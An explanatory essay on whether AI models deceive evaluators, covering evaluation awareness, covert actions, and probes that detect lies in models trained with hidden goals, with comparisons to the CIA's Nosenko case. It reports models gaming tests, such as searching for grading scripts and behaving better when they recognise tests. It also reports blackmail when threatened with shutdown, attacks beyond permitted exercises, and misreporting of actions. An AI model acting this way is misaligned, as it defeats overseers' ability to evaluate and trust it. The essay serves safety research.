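| Share of tests a deceptive model recognises (illustrative) | Chance of deception after a pass | Chance of deception after a failure |
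|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.4% | 61% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 56% |
| 90% | 9.4% | 20% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

Running more tests may add little evidence. Ten independent passes would favour honesty by about 2,800 to 1 at the 20% rate, but by only about 2 to 1 at the 90% rate. The passes are also rarely independent, because tests written by one team tend to share the same giveaways, so a model that recognises one will probably recognise the rest.

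Anthropic tested whether its model Claude Haiku 4.5 could be tempted to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for a crime, but it withheld the full results. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company explained that Haiku had often remarked that the scenarios were tests. Because the scenarios were all variants of three stories, Anthropic expected that Haiku had also recognised the ones it did not remark on.

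### How often models recognise tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from evaluations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and human judges scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of models carrying out tasks with software tools than on ordinary chats.

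Summerfield and colleagues object that sorting transcripts is a different skill from noticing that one is being tested. They point out that an image classifier can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing where its own computer is. The objection is fair, but there is also evidence from what models write during tests. Most recent models produce a *chain of thought*, a text in which they work through a problem before answering, and testers can count how often a model mentions there that it might be in a test.

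Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, recalled in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that Claude Sonnet 3.7 made such remarks in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. In a later experimental OpenAI model, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during training meant to improve its abilities. That model also regularly searched its files for the script that would grade it.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research studied whether reasoning about being tested affects a model's behaviour, using OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They counted *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. Covert actions became more common when they removed reasoning about evaluation from a model's chain of thought, and less common when they added such reasoning, using passages the model had written in other transcripts. The effect was only partial. Hobbhahn suggests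 that several considerations may have influenced the models, or that some hidden awareness remained after the visible words were deleted.

The same project trained both models to reason about a set of rules against deception. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, across more than 180 test environments that differed from those used in training. But after the training the models also mentioned evaluation more often (at least twice as often, by Hobbhahn's account), so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests. On conversations representative of real use, the training cut deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that it measured the two reductions differently, but a smaller drop on more realistic material is to be expected if recognising the tests caused part of the improvement.

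In a related experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed patterns in the model's internal activity that were associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. Suppressing the patterns might have disrupted the model in other ways, but the result is consistent with OpenAI and Apollo's, which came from a different method and different models.

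By early 2026, models' awareness that they were being tested had stopped at least one assessment. Apollo Research saw so much of this awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment (whether its goals match what its developers intend) without substantial further experiments. Apollo reported in the February entry of *Scheming research*, its running list of findings, that it had declined to give any formal assessment. In May it reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had yet observed.

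The most detailed recent figures are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model in September. Apollo had three days to test Astra in six environments. In one, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

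OpenAI also tried a test that was harder to recognise as one. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models, and had Astra and Sol each redo the last step in a simulated copy of the workspace. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 tasks and by Sol in 73. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is better evidence than the results of invented scenarios, because the tasks were real and mentions of a possible test were much rarer.

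It still depends on the models verbalising their awareness. When Hobbhahn sees a test in which 20% of responses mention evaluation, he wonders how far to trust the other 80%. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude Mythos 5 did not always verbalise its awareness. Astra writes shorter chains of thought than Sol and more often leaves out information that monitors need. So nobody knows which row of the table applies to the newest models, though the counts of verbalised awareness suggest a row well below the top.

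### The case that testers over-read bad behaviour

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, think that researchers have been too quick to conclude that AI systems are scheming. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers fond of their animals collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" at the sight of a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

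Summerfield and colleagues discuss a famous story about GPT-4, which supposedly hired a worker through TaskRabbit and claimed to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. In fact, a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In a much-cited study of *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance), the researchers had told or trained the models to give wrong answers, so the result may show only that models follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues accept the finding, from a study of cheating at chess, that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. But the study's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones.

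They also criticise Anthropic's blackmail experiment, in which a model learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The scenario put the model under strong pressure and left it no other way to reach its goal. The result shows that models can produce blackmail, but it is little evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary use. In many other experiments, a model receives two conflicting instructions and sometimes follows the more alarming one. Nobody would call a model dangerous for wavering in the same way between two harmless instructions.

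Some of Apollo Research's own results support this criticism. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* (2025) reports that the goals Apollo put in GPT-5's instructions significantly influenced how deceptively the model behaved.

One reply is that the stakes justify a low standard of proof. Summerfield and colleagues answer that letting the stakes affect how one reads the evidence leads to groupthink, and that weak studies damage the credibility of the whole field. They are right about the evidence, but a developer can take precautions against a danger while still considering it unlikely. Another reply is that models sometimes describe their deceptive plans in the chain of thought. Summerfield and colleagues call this suggestive, but note that the text may not reflect the process that produced the answer. They fully concede a third point, that apes, unlike AI models, were not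 getting more capable every few months.

Researchers have also improved their methods. The experiments that added and removed reasoning about evaluation compared the same models with and without it. Apollo ran 20,000 further trials of Astra in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. Astra falsified nothing in them, although at its earlier rate about 34 would have contained false labels. Such a control helps to show what the behaviour depends on, and the ape researchers had nothing like it.

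Models have now misbehaved outside invented scenarios too, by attacking real open-source software projects. After these attacks, the AI Security Institute built a test for Astra that simulated a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went outside the exercise and attacked simulated targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it more explicitly.

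Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was a simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence about what it would do in the real world. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits. A model that behaves recklessly whenever it believes it is in a test is therefore also dangerous, because it can mistake a real situation for a test.

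None of this proves deception. OpenAI attributes most of the misbehaviour it sees in coding work to eagerness to finish the task and a habit of treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. Those are serious faults, but an honest system could have them.

### When suspicion or trust stops answering to evidence

A critic of an AI system could repeat the reasoning used against Nosenko, so that no test result could count in the model's favour. If the model passed, the critic would conclude that it must have recognised the test. If its reasoning mentioned the test, the critic would say it behaved well only because it was being tested, and if its reasoning did not, that it was hiding its awareness. If the model failed, the critic would say it had shown its true character.

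Each step may be right in a particular case. Models do recognise tests, and they do not always say so. The mistake, as in Nosenko's case, is to count a good result as evidence of deception. Apollo avoided that mistake with Claude Opus 4.6 by declining to judge the model either way. Recognising a test is not misconduct, and OpenAI notes that reasoning about oversight is harmless in itself. An honest model may remark that a scenario looks artificial because it does look artificial.

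The experiments on o3 and o4-mini worked much like Heuer's predictive test, because the results could have weakened the suspicion that the models were behaving well because they were being tested. Covert actions increased after the researchers removed the reasoning about evaluation. If the rate had stayed the same, the suspicion would have lost support.

Trust can become as unfalsifiable as suspicion. A developer can attribute any failure to a contrived scenario, role play, an ambiguous instruction, an honest mistake or the model's awareness that the scenario wasn't real. Summerfield and colleagues show that such explanations are often plausible, which makes them easy to overuse. The CIA was similarly trusting of Aldrich Ames, who passed lie-detector tests while living far beyond his visible means. Graves cites the Senate Intelligence Committee's finding that the agency missed, mishandled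 or explained away the warning signs.

Developers are especially likely to err by holding good and bad results to different standards. If a scenario is too artificial for a failure to count, a pass in it should not count for much either. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden route to the answer. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI presented this as evidence of better alignment. Six days after publishing the report, it expanded the stated limitations to say that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

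In its September 2026 assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

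## What evidence could show whether an AI system is deceptive, and how should one act without it?

The best evidence would come from experiments in which investigators change a model's situation and see whether its honesty changes too. Detectors that work from a model's internal activity improved in 2026, but researchers have few confirmed cases of deception to check them against, so a detector's failure to find deception does not yet show that a model is honest. Developers can take precautions without waiting for proof, and those that take little money or effort may be worthwhile even when deception is unlikely. Drastic precautions need much stronger evidence.

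### What investigators can do that Angleton could not

When the CIA questioned Nosenko again, he remembered the earlier interrogations, but investigators can start an AI model from the same point thousands of times and change one detail. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that in OpenAI and Apollo's experiment on o3, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted it.

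Investigators can also examine a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on these numbers to detect a property such as deception. Researchers can test a probe on a *model organism*, a model they have deliberately trained to have a known flaw, such as a hidden goal. The CIA never had a supply of known plants to test its interrogators on in this way.

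These methods are limited because a planted flaw may differ from one that arises in ordinary training. Smith and colleagues note that standard fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) shapes what a model does but not necessarily what it believes. A model trained to misbehave whenever it sees a certain phrase may have learned only an automatic response to that phrase.

A detector may also stop working once developers use it in training. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave reported in 2025 that training against a lie detector can make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector.

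A model's apparent beliefs also change with the wording of a prompt more easily than a person's would, so an answer in one conversation may not show what the model believes in another.

### The labelling problem

To measure how often a detector is wrong, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that such examples are lacking because the label depends on what a model believes and wants. A false statement may be a reflex or part of a role the model is playing, or the prompt may have changed what the model believes.

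They illustrate the difference between reflex and strategy with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, it is probably not reasoning about the owner's beliefs. Researchers can test a model similarly by changing what it knows about the person it might be deceiving.

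In one case study, they gave Google's Gemini a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) saying that it was Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Gemini then maintained that it was Qwen. Without that prompt it identifies itself as Gemini, so a researcher might call the claim a lie. But Gemini was very hard to talk out of the claim, and gave it up only when they presented convincing evidence that it could not be Qwen, or used prompts similar to those people use to get around a model's safety training.

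For comparison, Smith and colleagues used prompts from MASK, a test of honesty in AI models. One of these casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards classified papers and has a security breach to hide from the president. Gemini almost always dropped such roles after the message "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" It also didn't hold on to the claim in the same way when told to *pretend* to be Qwen. They concluded that the original prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, Gemini was making an honest mistake, and a detector that flagged it as deceptive would be wrong. But a model determined to keep up a lie would also persist, so persistence alone doesn't show whether a model is lying or mistaken.

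Smith and colleagues considered five ways to address the problem and found none sufficient alone. Researchers could ignore a model's intentions and look only for statements it believes to be false, but they would still have to establish what it believes. They could use cases where a model writes out its deceptive plan, but a detector tested only on those might miss a model that plans without writing anything out. They could use model organisms, but these may not hold the beliefs that researchers tried to give them. Misbehaviour in ordinary use is more realistic but has more possible explanations. Finally, a detector built on simple lies might also work on sophisticated ones, but checking this would require confirmed examples of sophisticated lies.

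### What probes have detected

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), mainly at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, looked for known falsehoods without trying to judge intent. They trained probes on up to 152,980 transcripts, about half of which contained a known falsehood. Most of these falsehoods contradicted a fact established earlier in the same transcript, so nobody had to guess what the model believed.

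They then tested the probes on lies that no reader could detect from the text, using eight model organisms built from Qwen3.6-27B. Each had a hidden goal that it had been trained to deny. Cooney and colleagues had made seven of them, including one that invents citations when someone asks about AI safety. FAR.AI made the eighth, which steers users who ask about renting graphics chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs if its system prompt identifies them as business customers. It behaves normally with free users.

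The researchers asked each model whether it had a particular goal, either its real one or one it did not have. The models denied having either. The researchers deleted the chain of thought, so that the lies and the honest denials looked alike, and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" They then compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

They measured how often a probe scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest denial. Guessing would give 50%. The probes did so between 90.4% and 99.7% of the time on five of the eight models, 81% and 83% on two others, and only 63% on a model trained to underperform at mathematics. These results are much better than those of Cooney and colleagues, who had found probes ineffective in this setting.

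The probe worked best on the Bird Labs model. It caught 94% of the model's lies to business customers and wrongly flagged 2% of its honest denials, a likelihood ratio of 47. Suppose an investigator thought there was a 10% chance that another model was lying. If those rates held, a flag would raise that probability to 84%, and no flag would lower it to 0.7%. But when the Bird Labs model talked to free users, the probe flagged 2% of both false and honest denials, so its results carried no information about whether the model was lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in that setting. An auditor who tested only the free version would miss how the model behaves with business customers.

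The researchers also tried a simpler method, which was to ask the model a question and measure the probability it assigned to admitting the lie. This method's median score across the eight models was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the main probe, so the probe was not clearly better on these models.

The labelling objection still applies to part of this work, because even though the researchers ignored intent, they had to know what the models believed. After the poor result on the mathematics model, they concluded that the model probably did not believe it had the goal in that context, so the label was wrong, not the probe. Anyone could excuse a failed detector this way, but the researchers also tested their explanation. When they put an example of the hidden behaviour into the conversation, the probe's score rose to 93%, as one would expect if the model had previously been unaware of its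 goal. The explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the researchers did not know which answers were lies when they ran the original test.

The researchers also kept only the lies that a separate monitor had flagged by reading the model's chain of thought. The hidden-goal results are therefore weaker evidence about models that lie without writing anything incriminating there.

Another of their tests partly addresses the worry about planted flaws. Models developed in China often make false statements about politically sensitive subjects, and FAR.AI had not trained them to. The researchers collected both true and false answers from each model to the same questions. The probes distinguished them with scores of at least 98% on every model except the smallest. Because the models also gave true answers, the false ones probably weren't due to missing information. But this is a narrow kind of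 falsehood, and a probe that detects it might not detect a model hiding a plan of its own.

The probes also did well at monitoring agents instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside their official one. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of innocent steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a language model reading the agent's visible actions. Smith and colleagues might not call these agents deceptive, because they were following instructions, but that matters much less to a company that wants to stop harmful actions.

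### Access for outside evaluators

FAR.AI could do this work because the developers of these models had published them in full. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not done this with their strongest models, so outside evaluators depend on the access the companies allow. Apollo Research argues that evaluators need to see more than a model's answers, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic found written signs of this awareness in Claude Mythos Preview at a rate of 0.8%, and signs in the model's activations at a rate of 6.5%.

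Apollo wants evaluators to receive the model's raw chain of thought, its activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and permission to fine-tune the model. Apollo thinks that if a company can suppress a model's awareness of testing in its own experiments, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. It suggests using isolated facilities to protect trade secrets.

Apollo has a business interest in testing models, but its argument is sound. Evaluators who see only a model's answers cannot repeat the o3 experiment or check a company's account of its own probes. Apollo goes further and says evaluators must assume that models are always aware of being evaluated and that this awareness always affects results. That assumption is reasonable when planning a test, but concluding that it holds for a particular model would require evidence, because some models may behave the same way whether or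 not they notice the test.

### Heuer's criteria applied to AI

Heuer identified five criteria in the arguments about Nosenko, of which the predictive test applies best to AI systems and cost accounting applies worst.

*Motive* is little more than a reason to investigate. Any model with an unintended goal would have a reason to pass safety tests, but we cannot infer from this which models have such a goal. The CIA at least knew roughly what the KGB wanted. Smith and colleagues point out that biologists can assume an animal wants food, safety and a mate, and can work out its beliefs from what it does. Nobody knows which drives, if any, to attribute to a language model. There is also no good record of how often models deceive. In late 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that models of the time never deceived strategically in natural settings.

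*Anomalies and inconsistencies* are more useful as evidence with agents than with chatbots. A chatbot that contradicts itself may only be responding to a change of wording. The software that runs an agent can record the files the agent opens and the commands it runs, so investigators can compare what it did with what it reported. Testers can also run a model many times to find out what is normal for it, whereas the CIA had to guess what was normal for an officer in Nosenko's position.

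A *litmus test* needs a standard that investigators are sure of. Model organisms could provide that standard if they are labelled correctly. If researchers rely on a mislabelled model organism, they could choose a bad detector and then misjudge other models with it. The CIA made a similar mistake when it treated Nosenko as a known plant and misjudged other sources as a result.

The KGB's losses were evidence that Nosenko was a genuine defector, because his leads exposed its agents and microphones. A deceptive AI system loses nothing obvious by writing good code, and good work makes developers more likely to trust it with further tasks, so years of useful work are weak evidence about its goals. A model that revealed a real gap in how it is monitored would give up something a deceptive system might want. But it could know of other gaps, and investigators cannot add up its losses without knowing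 what it is trying to achieve.

A *predictive test* suits AI because investigators can produce new results on demand. Suppose they suspect that a model behaves honestly only when it notices a test. Before the experiment, they write down that they will remove its reasoning about being tested and measure how often it acts covertly. A rise of more than five percentage points will support the suspicion, and anything less will weaken it. They also plan a control in which they delete the same amount of unrelated reasoning, because any tampering might make a model behave worse.

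Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a rise is 80% likely if the suspicion is correct and 20% likely if it is not. Investigators who start out 10% confident in the suspicion would move to 31% after a rise and to 2.7% after a flat result. Some might want to explain a flat result by saying that the awareness was hidden too deeply to remove. They should say so beforehand and lower the 80% to match. If they lower it to 30%, a flat result reduces their confidence only to 8.9%, but a rise increases it only to 14%.

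### Acting without proof

Developers often have to act before such experiments are available. Let *p* be the probability that a system is deceptive. Let F be the loss from taking a precaution against an honest system (a false alarm), and M the loss from taking no precaution against a deceptive one (a miss). The expected loss is (1 − *p*) × F with the precaution and *p* × M without it, so the precaution is worthwhile when *p* is greater than F/(F + M). If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

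The table applies the formula to three precautions, on the assumption that a miss would cost 1,000 units.

| Precaution (illustrative) | Cost if the system is honest | Worthwhile if the probability of deception exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | 1 | 0.1% |
| Delaying a release | 20 | 2% |
| Abandoning the whole line of models | 500 | 33% |

Someone with a 10% suspicion should monitor the system and delay its release, but not abandon the whole line. The formula assumes the precaution prevents all the harm. If a delay would prevent only half of it, the threshold for delaying rises to 3.8%.

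Another advantage of reversible precautions is that developers can lift them if new evidence favours the system. A delay gives investigators time to find that evidence. By contrast, releasing Nosenko could not give him back the years he had spent in CIA confinement.

A low threshold can still be misused, because anyone who imagines a harmful enough miss can justify almost any precaution on weak evidence. The estimate of M should therefore include only the harm that the precaution would prevent, and F should include all the harm that a false alarm would cause. For the CIA, F included the intelligence it lost by treating genuine volunteers as plants.

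A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of innocent steps would raise 10,000 false alarms per million such steps. Checking each flagged step a second time might be practical, but shutting the system down each time would not be. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms may be a problem in real use. Smith and colleagues think developers need evidence that a detector works before they take disruptive steps, such as pausing a deployment, based only on its output.

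OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in September 2026. It had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October but dropped the plan after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026). One tested whether it stayed within what users had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported its own actions.

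OpenAI did not have to settle whether the model was deceptive in the strict sense. A model that misreports what it has done can harm its users whether the cause is a hidden goal or a bad habit, and the tests had already found this model misreporting its actions. OpenAI needed to estimate the chance of such harm after release, which was easier than estimating the chance of a hidden goal.

A false alarm would also have done OpenAI fairly little harm. Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it had new products to sell. OpenAI gave up or postponed an expected improvement in how well its models work without human help. A company's own staff may still be able to use a model withheld from customers, so internal use needs separate precautions.
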